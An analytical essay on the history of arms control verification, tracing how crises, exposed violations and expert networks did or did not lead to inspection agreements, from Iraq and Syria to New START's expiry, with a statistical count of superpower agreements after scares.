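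Syria joined the convention only after a gas attack. On 21 August 2013, rockets carrying the nerve agent sarin killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, outside Damascus. The government blamed rebels, and the United States and France threatened air strikes. On 14 September Washington and Moscow agreed on a plan to remove Syria's chemical weapons, and Syria acceded the same day. Later that month the OPCW's council gave inspectors the "immediate and unfettered right to inspect any and all sites" (OPCW, 2013), and they started work in October. The attack and the threat of force clearly caused the accession, but Syria could join within weeks only because the treaty and its inspectors already existed. Syria did not declare everything. In January 2026, after the fall of Bashar al-Assad's government, inspectors visited a military base with undeclared items that might count as chemical weapons (OPCW,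 2026). Al-Monitor's *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge* (2026) reported that by September they had confirmed the destruction of 42 aerial bombs. In November, Deutsch's *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (2026) reported that the OPCW might have to pause this work because it was short a quarter of its budget, largely because of unpaid American contributions.

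### What the IAEA missed in Iraq

Iraq had signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty and accepted comprehensive safeguards. IAEA inspectors regularly visited the Tuwaitha research centre near Baghdad to check the fuel for its research reactors, but they entered only the few buildings where Iraq had declared nuclear material. Elsewhere on the site, Iraqi scientists were secretly learning to enrich uranium, which means increasing the share of the isotope that a bomb needs. They used large electromagnets, a method that the United States had abandoned after the Second World War because it was inefficient. Western intelligence agencies were mostly looking for newer technology.

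Specialists had known about this gap for years. In June 1981, shortly after Israel bombed an unfinished reactor at Tuwaitha, Roger Richter, a former IAEA inspector, warned a US Senate committee that inspectors could check only what Iraq declared.

In November 1990, three months after Iraq invaded Kuwait, inspectors found all the declared reactor fuel in place. Iraq was already planning to take some of that fuel and make a bomb before anyone could stop it. The coalition's bombing ended the attempt. The IAEA learned of the plan only in 1995, after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected.

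In 1991 the UN Security Council made giving up nuclear, chemical and biological weapons a condition of the ceasefire, and Iraq had to admit inspectors with far greater powers. Iraq first declared that it had no banned nuclear material or equipment. A second declaration listed what outsiders already knew about but left out the enrichment plants at Tarmiya and Sharqat. In June inspectors photographed trucks carrying enrichment equipment away from a military site near Falluja, while Iraqi guards fired warning shots. Iraq admitted to the enrichment work the next month. In September another team found bomb-design documents in Baghdad and refused to give them back, so Iraqi officials held the team in a car park for four days.

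Hirsch (2004) describes the programme as far more advanced than almost anyone had suspected. Inspectors could uncover it because Iraq had lost the war that followed its invasion of Kuwait. Without that invasion, routine safeguards might have missed the programme for several more years.

### From "93+2" to the Additional Protocol

The IAEA began by using powers it already had. In February 1992 its governing board confirmed that inspectors could request "special inspections" of undeclared places. The agency requested one a year later in North Korea, where samples suggested that the government had produced more plutonium than it had admitted. North Korea refused to let inspectors into two suspected waste sites and announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which showed that the right to request an inspection was not enough to secure access.

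In March 1993 South Africa revealed that it had built six nuclear bombs and dismantled them before signing the treaty. Its government cooperated, but inspectors still had to work out whether it had declared everything, and they could not do that with the old accounting checks. *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, a series of interviews from the American government laboratory PNNL, traces the later reforms to all three countries.

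The agency launched "Programme 93+2" in 1993 to prepare better safeguards within two years, in time for a conference on the treaty's future. Under existing agreements, it could introduce some measures, such as wiping surfaces at declared sites for traces of nuclear material. Others needed new legal authority, so the IAEA's board approved a model agreement, the Additional Protocol, on 15 May 1997.

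A state that adopts the Additional Protocol has to report much more, including its uranium mines, its research on making nuclear fuel, its factories for specialised equipment such as centrifuge parts, and the purpose of every building on a nuclear site. Inspectors also gain access to four kinds of place:

- They can enter any building on a nuclear site at 24 hours' notice, or normally two hours' notice if they are already there for another inspection.
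- They can visit uranium mines, closed nuclear plants and certain other places that hold nuclear material outside the usual checks, at 24 hours' notice.
- They can visit declared laboratories and equipment factories that hold no nuclear material, in order to resolve a question or an inconsistency.
- They can ask to take environmental samples, such as dust or soil, at any other location they name.

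Under the last two rights, a state that cannot provide access must make every reasonable effort to satisfy the agency in another way, for example by letting it take samples nearby. The state can also use managed access to protect commercial secrets. Inspectors still cannot go wherever they like, but the first right would have let them into the neighbouring buildings at Tuwaitha. The fourth would have let them ask for samples at Tarmiya, where enrichment could have left telltale particles.

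Like Baker, Pierre Goldschmidt (2012), a former head of the IAEA's safeguards department, says Iraq's secret programme "set in motion" the higher standard. The sequence of events supports them, since governments had tolerated a known gap for two decades and started closing it within a year of finding out what Iraq had done. They extended an existing inspectorate and could copy from the new chemical convention. Kenyon notes that the IAEA was quick to cite the convention's challenge inspections as a precedent.

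Even so, negotiations on the protocol did not finish until six years after the war. Adopting it is voluntary, so a government with something to hide can keep the older, weaker safeguards. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation counted 138 states that had put the protocol into effect by December 2021.

### The scientists who prepared the test ban

No exposed violation prompted the work on monitoring a complete nuclear test ban. In 1976 Sweden, which was neutral in the Cold War, proposed that scientists design a monitoring network before governments had agreed to a ban. The Geneva disarmament conference set up the Group of Scientific Experts on 22 July that year. Its members, mostly seismologists, returned to the problem of telling underground explosions from earthquakes.

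The group kept meeting after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan and after the missile talks broke down in 1983. By March 1986 it had held 21 formal sessions, according to the Conference on Disarmament (1986). Governments could let the work continue because it didn't commit them to anything.

At first, the group planned for each country to send brief descriptions of seismic signals, such as arrival times and strength, over the weather services' communications network. A data centre would combine reports from several stations to locate each event, and could ask for the full recordings when necessary. The group tested this system in late 1984. A second test in 1991 made much more use of full recordings, because computers and communications had improved. The third test began full operation on 1 January 1995, with many stations sending their recordings continuously to an experimental centre near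 Washington.

Governments had begun negotiating the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty a year earlier, with instructions to take the group's work into account. Besides seismic monitoring, the treaty's network monitors the air and oceans for the sound of explosions and samples the air for radioactive material. Ringdal (1996) considered seismic monitoring the most developed of these methods and credited this largely to the group.

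The end of the Cold War explains why the treaty talks started when they did. The Soviet Union had stopped testing in 1990 and the United States in 1992. Many states without nuclear weapons also wanted a test ban in return for making the Non-Proliferation Treaty permanent. In May 1995, governments set 1996 as the deadline. French tests in the Pacific later that year caused widespread protests and added to the pressure, but by then the negotiations were well under way and the monitoring design was in its third trial.

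The experts' preparation made it easier to finish a complicated treaty in less than three years. It did not create the political will to start, since governments took more than seventeen years to open negotiations after setting up the group. It also left some arguments about inspection unsettled. Under the treaty, an on-site inspection needs the votes of at least 30 of the 51 council members, whereas a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council vote against it.

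India blocked agreement in Geneva in August 1996, so supporters took the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it in September. The treaty cannot enter into force until 44 named countries ratify it, and several, including the United States and China, have not. Its sensors operate anyway and detected all six of North Korea's nuclear tests between 2006 and 2017.

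## 1995 to 2026: crises that left little behind, and the end of US-Russian inspections

Histories of arms control usually work back from a treaty to the crisis that led to it, so they miss crises that led to no treaty. Wan and colleagues count 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s, when Washington and Moscow were on unusually good terms. They count none in the 2000s, although that decade included a collision between American and Chinese military aircraft and a ten-month standoff between India and Pakistan.

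### The Norwegian rocket and the centre that never opened

On 25 January 1995 scientists launched a rocket from the Norwegian coast to study the northern lights. Norway had launched 607 research rockets since 1962, but this one was much bigger, about the size of an American Trident II submarine missile, according to the Nuclear Museum. The scientists had asked their foreign ministry in December to warn neighbouring countries, but the warning never reached the Russian radar operators. Russian planners feared that a single missile exploding high above the country might blind their radars before a larger attack.

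President Yeltsin announced the next day that he had used his "nuclear briefcase", which connects the president to his military commanders, for the first time. Peter Pry, a former CIA official, later called the alarm the most dangerous moment of the missile age. Russia Matters' *The Rocket Launch That Didn’t Start a Nuclear War With Russia* (2020) presents such accounts alongside Russian ones, several of which are much calmer. Podvig rated the danger at 3 out of 10 and thought it plausible that officials had staged the briefcase scene for Yeltsin the day after the alarm. The newspaper Kommersant suggested at the time that Yeltsin, whose army was struggling in Chechnya, wanted to remind the West that Russia was still a nuclear power.

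Unlike Petrov's false alarm in 1983, this near-miss became public within two days. It also exposed a gap in the agreement under which Washington and Moscow had, since 1988, notified each other before launching long-range missiles. The National Academy of Sciences' *Regional Ballistic Missile Defense in the Context of Strategic Stability* (2021) points out that the agreement did not cover launches by other countries.

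In September 1998 Presidents Clinton and Yeltsin announced a plan to share warning data. In June 2000 Clinton and Yeltsin's successor, Vladimir Putin, agreed to set up a joint centre in Moscow, where American and Russian officers would compare what their countries' sensors had detected. The rocket was probably one reason for the plan, but American officials emphasised the poor state of Russia's warning system, which had deteriorated further since 1995.

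The centre was cheap, and the two militaries had already run a temporary version in Colorado when the year 2000 began, in case a computer fault caused a false alarm. Nextgov's *U.S., Russia launch joint missile-warning center* (2000) reported that the permanent one would cost $7 million, occupy a renovated schoolhouse and be ready by June 2001.

The Joint Data Exchange Center never opened. Russia wanted the United States to pay tax on the equipment it brought in and to accept liability for the construction work. American officials feared setting a precedent, Fox News reported in 2001. The lawyers were still arguing in 2008. The U.S. State Department's leaked cable *June 25, 2008 U.S.-Russia Joint Data Exchange Center (JDEC) Legal Experts Meeting* (2008) records a Russian official asking what damage the Americans had in mind. The Americans suggested that a drunken visitor might destroy some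 computers, or that someone might have an accident in the car park. The agreement expired after ten years.

Badly frightened governments would probably have overruled the tax lawyers. The two countries were also quarrelling over American missile defence, and the new Bush administration was reviewing its whole policy towards Moscow. A signed agreement, a successful trial and a recent near-miss were not enough to get the centre built. Even if it had opened, it would have been a communication link, with no right to inspect anything.

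### Unanswered calls between Washington and Beijing

In January 1998 the United States and China signed the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which their officers meet to discuss safety at sea. Unlike the US-Soviet agreement of 1972, it set no rules for how captains and pilots should behave. That April the two governments announced a secure telephone link between their presidents. *Seatbelts for Speeders* (Freeman and McFarland, 2026) dates the start of negotiations on the link to the aftermath of the 1996 Taiwan Strait confrontation.

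The presidents' link soon failed. In May 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade by mistake. China's president, Jiang Zemin, suspended military contacts and for several days refused to take Clinton's call. On 1 April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American EP-3 reconnaissance plane over the South China Sea. The Chinese pilot died, and the damaged EP-3 landed on the Chinese island of Hainan, where the authorities held its crew for 11 days. President George W. Bush tried and failed 12 times to reach Jiang, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *US-China conundrum*.

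After the fatal collision, the United States and China took until 2014 to agree on rules like those the American and Soviet navies had adopted, and the 2014 rules were not legally binding.

In 2008 the two defence ministries agreed on a telephone link of their own. Fortune's *U.S. military called China on a crisis hotline* (2023) explains that one side must request a call, and the other may take 48 hours or more to respond. In March 2009, when Chinese vessels surrounded an American surveillance ship, the Americans called but nobody picked up, and the two militaries did not talk until about 24 hours later. David Sedney, who negotiated the link for the Pentagon, said Chinese officers would answer test calls and accept holiday greetings, but on anything sensitive they would promise to call back and then not do so.

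On 4 February 2023, an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States. Within hours, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin requested a call with his Chinese counterpart, who refused. China's defense ministry said the United States had "not created the proper atmosphere" for one. American commanders had also failed to reach their Chinese counterparts the previous August, when House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan.

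According to Freeman and McFarland, Chinese leaders think a hotline encourages American patrols near China by making them seem safer. Chinese officials also will not talk to foreigners in an emergency until their leaders have agreed on a position, which can take days. But the defence link did work in the autumn of 2020, when Beijing feared that President Trump might start a conflict before the American election and General Mark Milley used the link to reassure his Chinese counterpart. China seems to have welcomed the call because it wanted to know what the Americans were planning.

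Several of these crises led to new talks about communication, which partly supports the idea that scares produce hotlines. But Beijing has often used such talks to repair relations afterwards, without committing to answer in the next crisis. The AI incident channel of September 2026 connects the same two governments.

Some specialists think that only a crisis on the scale of the one over Cuba in 1962 would produce a link that China would reliably use. Freeman and McFarland argue that waiting for such a crisis is too great a gamble for either side. They recommend quieter channels that China would have less reason to suspend, such as meetings between retired officers.

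### India and Pakistan

India and Pakistan have had repeated crises, and have also signed several agreements to reduce the risk of nuclear war.

| Date | Crisis or agreement | Order of events |
|---|---|---|
| 1986–1987 | Crisis: a huge Indian exercise, Brasstacks, leads Pakistan to move its forces | Began 11 months after the leaders had agreed not to attack nuclear sites |
| December 1988 | Agreement: neither country will attack the other's nuclear installations | Signed after Brasstacks, but agreed orally before it |
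| 1990 | Crisis: an uprising in Kashmir raises fears of war | Came before the notification agreements |
| April 1991 | Agreements: notice of large exercises and troop movements, and limits on military flights near the border | Followed the 1990 crisis |
| February 1999 | Lahore agreements: promises to give notice of missile tests and nuclear accidents | Followed both countries' nuclear tests of May 1998 and preceded the Kargil war |
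| May–July 1999 | Crisis: the two armies fight near Kargil, in Kashmir | Began less than three months after Lahore |
| 2001–2002 | Crisis: armies mobilise after an attack on India's parliament | Came before the agreements of 2005 and 2007 |
| October 2005 | Agreement: notice of ballistic missile tests | Followed the standoff, but carried out a promise from Lahore |
| February 2007 | Agreement: notice of accidents with nuclear weapons | Followed the standoff, but carried out a promise from Lahore |
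| February 2019 | Crisis: air strikes after a suicide bombing in Kashmir | No new nuclear agreement followed |
| May 2025 | Crisis: four days of missile, drone and air attacks | A ceasefire followed, but no new nuclear agreement |

The 1991 agreements are the clearest case of a crisis producing results. During the 1990 crisis, each army worried about what the other's troop movements meant. The two governments started talks that July, and within nine months they agreed to announce such movements in advance. Outside pressure may also have helped, since the American envoy Robert Gates visited both capitals in May 1990 to urge restraint.

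Rajiv Gandhi of India and Zia ul-Haq of Pakistan announced the pledge not to attack nuclear sites in December 1985, before the Brasstacks crisis, so the crisis did not prompt the idea. Gandhi signed the pledge after the crisis with Benazir Bhutto, who had just become Pakistan's prime minister after Zia's death. Every January since 1992, even in 2002 when their armies faced each other across the border, the two governments have exchanged lists of the sites it covers, though neither can check whether the other's list is complete.

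The Lahore promises came from a different sort of shock, the nuclear tests of 1998, which had brought India and Pakistan under heavy foreign pressure. But Pakistani troops were already moving into the mountains above Kargil when the Indian prime minister, Atal Bihari Vajpayee, arrived in Lahore. The fighting at Kargil and the standoff of 2001 to 2002 probably delayed the detailed agreements. The standoff may also have helped bring them about, since fear of another one could have encouraged the 2003 ceasefire and the talks that followed.

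A more recent near-miss led to no agreement. In March 2022 India accidentally fired an unarmed cruise missile into Pakistan and took two days to acknowledge it publicly. The 2005 agreement covers planned tests of ballistic missiles, so it did not apply. India dismissed three officers, but the two countries did not extend the agreement to cruise missiles.

None of these agreements allows an inspection. After nearly forty years of crises, India and Pakistan still have only communication links and confidence-building measures.

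### How the United States and Russia lost their inspections

The INF Treaty's inspections ended on schedule in 2001, but its ban on the missiles remained. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a ground-launched cruise missile with a range the treaty prohibited. Russia denied it. The two governments argued for five years, and in August 2019 the United States withdrew from the treaty.

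The discovery of Iraq's secret programme had led to stricter inspections after 1991, but the accusation against Russia led to the end of a treaty. Iraq had just lost a war, and other governments could strengthen a system that covered many countries, whereas nobody could force Russia to accept more inspectors. Some American officials also wanted the United States to leave the treaty so that it could build the missiles it banned, because China had many of them and had never joined.

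That left New START, which took effect in 2011. It limited each country to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed long-range missiles and heavy bombers. Each could make 18 on-site inspections a year, and the two countries exchanged data and notified each other of changes to their forces.

The United States and Russia agreed to suspend New START inspections in 2020 because of the COVID-19 pandemic. In February 2021 Presidents Biden and Putin extended the treaty for five years, two days before it would have expired. But inspections had not resumed when Russia invaded Ukraine a year later. In August 2022 Russia refused to admit American inspectors, saying it was retaliating for a ban on Russian flights, according to The Washington Times (2023).

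In February 2023 Putin suspended Russia's participation in the treaty. NTI's *The End of New START* quotes him as blaming American support for Ukraine and "other hostile actions of the west". Russia said it would keep to the numerical limits but stopped sending data. The United States then withheld its own data and barred Russian inspectors.

The US government found no sign of a large Russian build-up, but it could no longer confirm that Russia was obeying the warhead limit, because satellites cannot see inside missiles. FAS's *The Aftermath* quotes an American assessment that Russia "may have exceeded" the limit by a small number during parts of 2024.

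In September 2025 Putin offered to observe New START's limits for another year after the treaty expired, without verification. Trump called this a good idea but never formally accepted. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (Liang, 2026) reports that American officials wanted a new treaty that would also cover China's growing arsenal and Russia's shorter-range nuclear weapons. China refused to join disarmament talks at that stage. Six days after the expiry, Russian foreign minister Sergei Lavrov said Russia would keep to the old limits as long as the United States did.

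### Could Ukraine do what Cuba did?

When Putin invaded Ukraine in February 2022, he warned that anyone who interfered would face consequences they had never seen. Three days later, he ordered his nuclear forces to a higher level of readiness. In September, as Russia lost ground, he repeated the threat and said he was not bluffing.

That October, Buchleiter argued that the danger might eventually revive arms control. He compared Putin with Khrushchev in 1962, another leader gambling from weakness. A frightening experience might bring Putin back to negotiations, and if nuclear weapons failed to win him the war, he might be more willing to limit the shorter-range ones. Buchleiter admitted that the chances of this were remote. He put more hope in a successor, since relations had improved after Khrushchev's colleagues removed him in 1964, and he wanted American officials to have proposals ready.

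So far, the war has mostly undone existing arrangements. The United States broke off strategic stability talks with Russia in 2022, and Russia ended the New START inspections and withdrew its ratification of the nuclear test ban in 2023. The one modest exception was a telephone line that the two militaries set up in March 2022 to avoid accidental clashes.

The comparison with Cuba also has a basic weakness. In 1962 the superpowers did not inspect each other's nuclear forces, so neither could punish the other by stopping inspections, the way Russia could in 2022. Khrushchev and Kennedy also kept the hotline separate from their larger disputes after the missile crisis, while Putin made New START depend on Western policy towards Ukraine.

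But Buchleiter was writing about what might happen after the danger had passed. The Cuban crisis ended in 13 days, whereas the war in Ukraine was still going on in November 2026, so his prediction remains untested. The war also did not cause every loss. The INF Treaty ended before the invasion, and Washington turned down Putin's offer on New START at least partly because of China.

On 19 November 2026 Trump, Putin and China's president, Xi Jinping, met in Shenzhen. They repeated Reagan and Gorbachev's statement that nobody can win a nuclear war, and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reported that they set no timetable. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) reported that Xi's remarks left out China's usual condition that the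 United States and Russia make deep cuts before China joins any talks.

Trump seems to have put nuclear weapons on the agenda himself, and he had been calling for such talks since his first term, before the war in Ukraine. The Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) pointed out that the three countries already had a nuclear dialogue with Britain and France, which had achieved nothing tangible since 2010. According to the Russian state outlet RT, Deputy Foreign Minister Sergei Ryabkov said the day after the summit that there were no grounds to expect formal talks, either with the United States alone or with China as well.

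## What the whole record shows when the cases are counted

A treaty that followed a crisis might have come anyway, and we can't always find out by studying it more closely. Another test is to count agreements. If scares made the superpowers more willing to sign them, they should have signed more in the years just after a scare than in an equal number of quieter years.

### Twenty-four agreements and four scares

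About 350 months passed between the end of the Cuban missile crisis on 28 October 1962 and the end of the Soviet Union in December 1991. Three more scares stand out in that time: the war alert of October 1973, the American false alarms from November 1979 to June 1980, and the Soviet false alarm and the Able Archer exercise from September to November 1983.

If we allow two years after each scare for an agreement, the Cuban missile crisis and the 1973 alert cover 24 months each. The false alarms of 1979 and 1980 cover 31, because the two years restart with the last alarm, and the 1983 scare covers a little over 25. The total is about 105 months, or 30 percent of the period.

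The table lists 24 agreements that both governments signed in those 350 months, including treaties with many other members. It leaves out amendments, general pledges of good behaviour and the conventions on civil nuclear accidents.

| Signed | Agreement | Shock in the previous two years | Right of on-site inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 June 1963 | Hotline | Cuba | No |
| 5 August 1963 | Limited Test Ban Treaty | Cuba | No |
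| 27 January 1967 | Outer Space Treaty | None | Only on the Moon and other celestial bodies |
| 1 July 1968 | Non-Proliferation Treaty | None | Only in states without nuclear weapons |
| 11 February 1971 | Seabed Treaty, banning nuclear weapons on the ocean floor | None | No |
| 30 September 1971 | Nuclear accidents agreement | None | No |
| 30 September 1971 | Hotline satellite links | None | No |
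| 10 April 1972 | Biological Weapons Convention | None | No |
| 25 May 1972 | Incidents at Sea Agreement | None | No |
| 26 May 1972 | ABM Treaty | None | No |
| 26 May 1972 | SALT I | None | No |
| 3 July 1974 | Threshold Test Ban Treaty | 1973 alert | No |
| 1 August 1975 | Helsinki Final Act, with notice of large exercises | 1973 alert | No |
| 28 May 1976 | Peaceful Nuclear Explosions Treaty | None | Yes, for large groups of explosions |
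| 18 May 1977 | Ban on changing the environment as a weapon | None | No |
| 18 June 1979 | SALT II | None | No |
| 17 July 1984 | Hotline fax machines | 1983 scare | No |
| 19 September 1986 | Stockholm Document | Chernobyl | Yes |
| 15 September 1987 | Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers | Chernobyl | No |
| 8 December 1987 | INF Treaty | Chernobyl | Yes |
| 31 May 1988 | Notice of missile launches | None | No |
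| 12 June 1989 | Rules for forces operating near each other | None | No |
| 19 November 1990 | Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe | None | Yes |
| 31 July 1991 | START I | None | Yes |

Five of the 24 agreements, or 21 percent, came within two years of one of the four scares. None of the five included a right to on-site inspection. The superpowers signed an agreement about every 21 months in the aftermath of a scare and about every 13 months at other times.

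If the 24 agreements had fallen at random across the period, about seven would have come after a scare. The chance of getting five or fewer is

Σ C(24, k) × 0.3ᵏ × 0.7²⁴⁻ᵏ ≈ 0.23, for k from 0 to 5

where C(24, k) is the number of ways to pick k agreements out of 24. Luck alone would produce a result this low almost one time in four. The count is therefore poor evidence that scares discouraged agreements, but it gives no support at all to the idea that they encouraged them.

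Five agreements on the list opened Soviet territory to foreign inspectors or observers: the 1976 treaty on peaceful explosions, the Stockholm Document, the INF Treaty, the treaty on conventional forces and START I. None of them came within two years of any of the four scares. That would happen by chance about 17 percent of the time.

If the Chernobyl disaster of April 1986 is counted as a fifth shock, the two years after each shock cover 37 percent of the period and include eight agreements, or 33 percent of the total. The agreements still do not cluster after shocks, but Stockholm and INF are now among those that followed one. They can be cited as evidence that inspectors come only after disasters, but Chernobyl was a civil accident, and Gorbachev had publicly offered on-site inspection three months before it.

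### How the choices change the result

The two-year limit is arbitrary, so it is worth trying others with the original four scares.

| Time allowed after each scare | Share of the period | Agreements | Share of agreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 16% | 4 | 17% |
| Two years | 30% | 5 | 21% |
| Three years | 44% | 7 | 29% |
| Five years | 65% | 12 | 50% |

Agreements don't clearly cluster after scares in any version of the count. Allowing more time between a scare and an agreement makes it easy to find an earlier scare for almost any treaty, since most of the period falls within five years after a scare.

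The choice of scares matters more. Without the false alarms of 1979 and 1980, the remaining three scares cover 21 percent of the months and 21 percent of the agreements, as expected by chance. Adding a scare can have a much larger effect. *How to Think About Nuclear Crises* (Bell and Macdonald 2019) mentions several other events that scholars usually call nuclear crises, including a 1970 dispute over a Soviet submarine base at Cienfuegos in Cuba. The dispute ended within weeks, but the superpowers signed seven of the 24 agreements in the next two years. If it is included, the scares cover 12 agreements instead of five, which is half the total, and 37 percent of the months.

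Cienfuegos probably had little to do with most of those seven agreements. The SALT talks had begun ten months before the dispute, and Britain had proposed the biological weapons treaty in 1968. Yet a researcher could defend either including the dispute or leaving it out, and the two choices lead to opposite conclusions. Bell and Macdonald make a similar point about research on whether nuclear weapons affect crisis outcomes, where the findings vary with which cases researchers select and how they code them.

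The count can also depend on whether treaties are dated by when they were signed or when they took effect. The Christian Science Monitor's *Geneva Summit. Key nuclear arms control treaties signed by US and USSR* uses the years they took effect for the Non-Proliferation Treaty (1970) and the Seabed Treaty (1972). Dated the same way, the INF Treaty would fall in June 1988, five weeks too late to count as following Chernobyl.

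There is also no single obvious list of agreements. Atomic Archive's *Arms Control Treaties* includes the 1974 Vladivostok accord, which was only an outline for SALT II. A longer list might add that accord, the 1973 agreement on preventing nuclear war, the early 1980s conventions on protecting nuclear material and on inhumane weapons, and three smaller agreements from 1989 and 1990. Eight of the resulting 31 agreements, or 26 percent, would fall within two years of the original four scares.

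### Why so few cases cannot settle it

At least 12 of the 24 agreements would have had to follow a scare for the probability of getting that many by luck to fall below 5 percent. If scares doubled the rate at which the superpowers signed agreements, only about 11 would follow one on average, so a sample of 24 could easily miss a large effect.

The cases are also not independent. The superpowers signed six of the 24 agreements in the eight months from September 1971 to May 1972, during a single improvement in relations. Counting them as six separate decisions exaggerates the amount of evidence. There are also only four scares to compare with the agreements.

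Bad relations also complicate the count, because they make scares more likely and agreements harder. In 1983 the same hostility that made Able Archer dangerous was already wrecking the missile talks. If scares pushed leaders towards agreement but mostly happened when relations were poor, the two effects could cancel out in the count. Detailed evidence of who changed position, and the reasons they gave at the time, is therefore worth more than the percentages.

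Over the whole period, treaties followed crises no more often than they would have by chance. This weakens one common argument for the view that arms control needs a scare, which is that treaties have tended to follow crises.

### The missing cases

A fair test of whether crises lead to agreements must include crises that were followed by agreements, crises that were not, and quiet periods with and without agreements. The hotline followed the Cuban missile crisis, but the false alarms of 1979 and 1980 were followed by 31 months without any agreement on the list.

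Secrecy keeps other cases out of the count. Nobody outside the Soviet military could have counted Petrov's false alarm until the 1990s, and records of other near-misses may still be in closed archives. Each one would mean that some months that seem quiet actually followed a scare. Failed negotiations are easier to find but less famous than treaties, so counts tend to omit them too.

*Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (Scharre and Lamberth, 2022) compares successful and unsuccessful attempts at arms control, from ancient prohibitions to modern treaties, and concludes that arms control between states is the exception. It builds on two earlier lists of factors that make a weapon easier or harder to control, six from Sean Watts and eight from Rebecca Crootof. Watts and Crootof both put most weight on how effective the weapon is. Neither lists a recent crisis or near-miss as a factor,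 though both recognise that public disapproval, which an incident might cause, can help.

A count of superpower agreements before 1992 largely leaves out the shocks most clearly linked to new inspections: Pasechnik's defection in 1989, the discovery of Iraq's nuclear programme in 1991, and the gas attack on Ghouta in 2013. These were exposed violations or damaging incidents, whereas the count is mainly used to test the role of crises and near-misses. But a list of only those three would be just as selective, because it would omit the Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak of 1979 and the anthrax letters of 2001, which led to no inspections.

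### Do leaders learn from crises?

Some shocks may matter because leaders learn from them. In *Nuclear learning and U.S.–Soviet security regimes*, Nye (1987) identified different degrees of learning in five areas: the weapons' destructive power, the problem of controlling them, their spread to other countries, the stability of the arms race and the structure of nuclear forces. He distinguished simple learning, in which a government finds a better way to reach the same goal, from complex learning, in which it changes its priorities.

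The hotline is an example of the simple kind of learning. Kennedy and Khrushchev found in October 1962 that their messages were too slow, and they fixed the problem without giving up any weapons. But Nye's theory does not depend on crises. It holds that governments can also learn from the agreements they join, which makes further agreements easier. The START I negotiators, for example, had no recent scare but learned from three years of INF inspections.

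*Back from the Brink* (Weil, 2011), an undergraduate thesis, tested directly whether a crisis changed a leader's beliefs. It compared three accounts of Khrushchev's policy from 1955 to 1963: he updated his beliefs after each success or failure, he changed them only after a "formative event", or experts persuaded him. Weil treated each year as a case and classified Khrushchev's approach to Washington as coercion or accommodation. After also considering the military balance, domestic politics and the quarrel with China, Weil concluded that leaders are most likely to learn after a formative event, which for Khrushchev was the Cuban missile crisis.

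Weil's thesis addresses the right question, but its evidence comes from one leader and one formative event, and Weil has to infer what Khrushchev believed from what he did. Weil carefully distinguishes a leader's change of mind from a change of tactics. Khrushchev's acceptance of a limited test ban in July 1963 could be either, since he had reasons to want a treaty even if his view of nuclear war had not changed.

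Rivals can also learn opposite lessons from the same crisis. *The Challenges of Nuclear Learning in South Asia* (Khan and Jacobs, 2014) studies India and Pakistan in the decade after their 1998 nuclear tests. After the standoff of 2001 to 2002, Indian officials concluded that mobilising the army could force Pakistan to change its policy, while Pakistani officials concluded that their own mobilisation and nuclear weapons had deterred India. The Indian lesson eventually led to Cold Start, a doctrine for fast, limited attacks, which did little to make inspections more likely.

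Khan and Jacobs found that the crises of that decade kept interrupting nuclear learning, though each side drew lessons from them. India and Pakistan made their most sustained effort at peace between 2003 and 2008, and the Mumbai terrorist attacks of November 2008 badly damaged it. American diplomats also helped defuse almost every crisis, so it is unclear whether the two countries had learned to avoid war on their own. For a crisis to produce an agreement, both sides need to learn compatible lessons, and Kennedy and Khrushchev may have been unusual in doing so.

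Cameron's explanation relies much less on learning. On this view, the superpowers used the test ban, the Non-Proliferation Treaty and SALT to protect their position against a stronger Germany, the spread of the bomb and restless allies. They shared these worries whether or not a recent scare had changed anyone's beliefs. The explanation fits the Non-Proliferation Treaty especially well, because that treaty placed most of its burdens on other countries.

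### Experts who cross borders

Political scientists use the term "epistemic community" for a network of specialists who share an understanding of a problem and of what to do about it. In a 1992 article, Emanuel Adler argued that American scientists and strategists, including Schelling, formed one around 1960. They developed the idea that rivals could make war less likely by limiting certain weapons, brought it into the Kennedy administration, and helped spread it to Moscow.

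The ABM Treaty is the best case for this explanation. At Glassboro in June 1967, Kosygin rejected the American argument that missile defences would fuel the arms race. Five years later his government signed a treaty based largely on that argument, and no superpower war scare in those years accounts for the change. But experts did not get everything they wanted. Cameron recounts that by 1985 Schelling thought arms control had "gone off the tracks", because negotiators were arguing over numbers of weapons and leaving more dangerous technology unlimited.

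In *Unarmed Forces*, Evangelista traces how foreign scientists and physicians influenced Soviet policy from Khrushchev to Gorbachev. The main groups were Pugwash and International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War. Abrams (2001), who was not a neutral judge because he had helped found the physicians' group, called the book's argument powerful and noted that Evangelista had tested it against other explanations.

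Three of the scientists, von Hippel, Sagdeev and Cochran (2026), recall in *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War nuclear arms race* that the physicist Evgeny Velikhov accompanied Gorbachev to Britain in December 1984 and became a close adviser. In October 1985 Velikhov proposed a private laboratory to detect nuclear tests. At a Moscow workshop in May 1986, Cochran suggested joint seismic stations, and Velikhov got official approval over a weekend. The US House of Representatives voted in August 1986 to suspend most nuclear tests if Moscow did the same, but supporters needed six years to win over the Senate.

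The contrast suggests why experts could matter more in Moscow than their numbers would imply. A Soviet scientist mainly had to persuade the leader, while an American scientist who persuaded a congressman still had many others to persuade. This also made the Soviet experts dependent on the leader. They had been talking to American scientists for decades, but their influence on inspection grew sharply only after Gorbachev took power.

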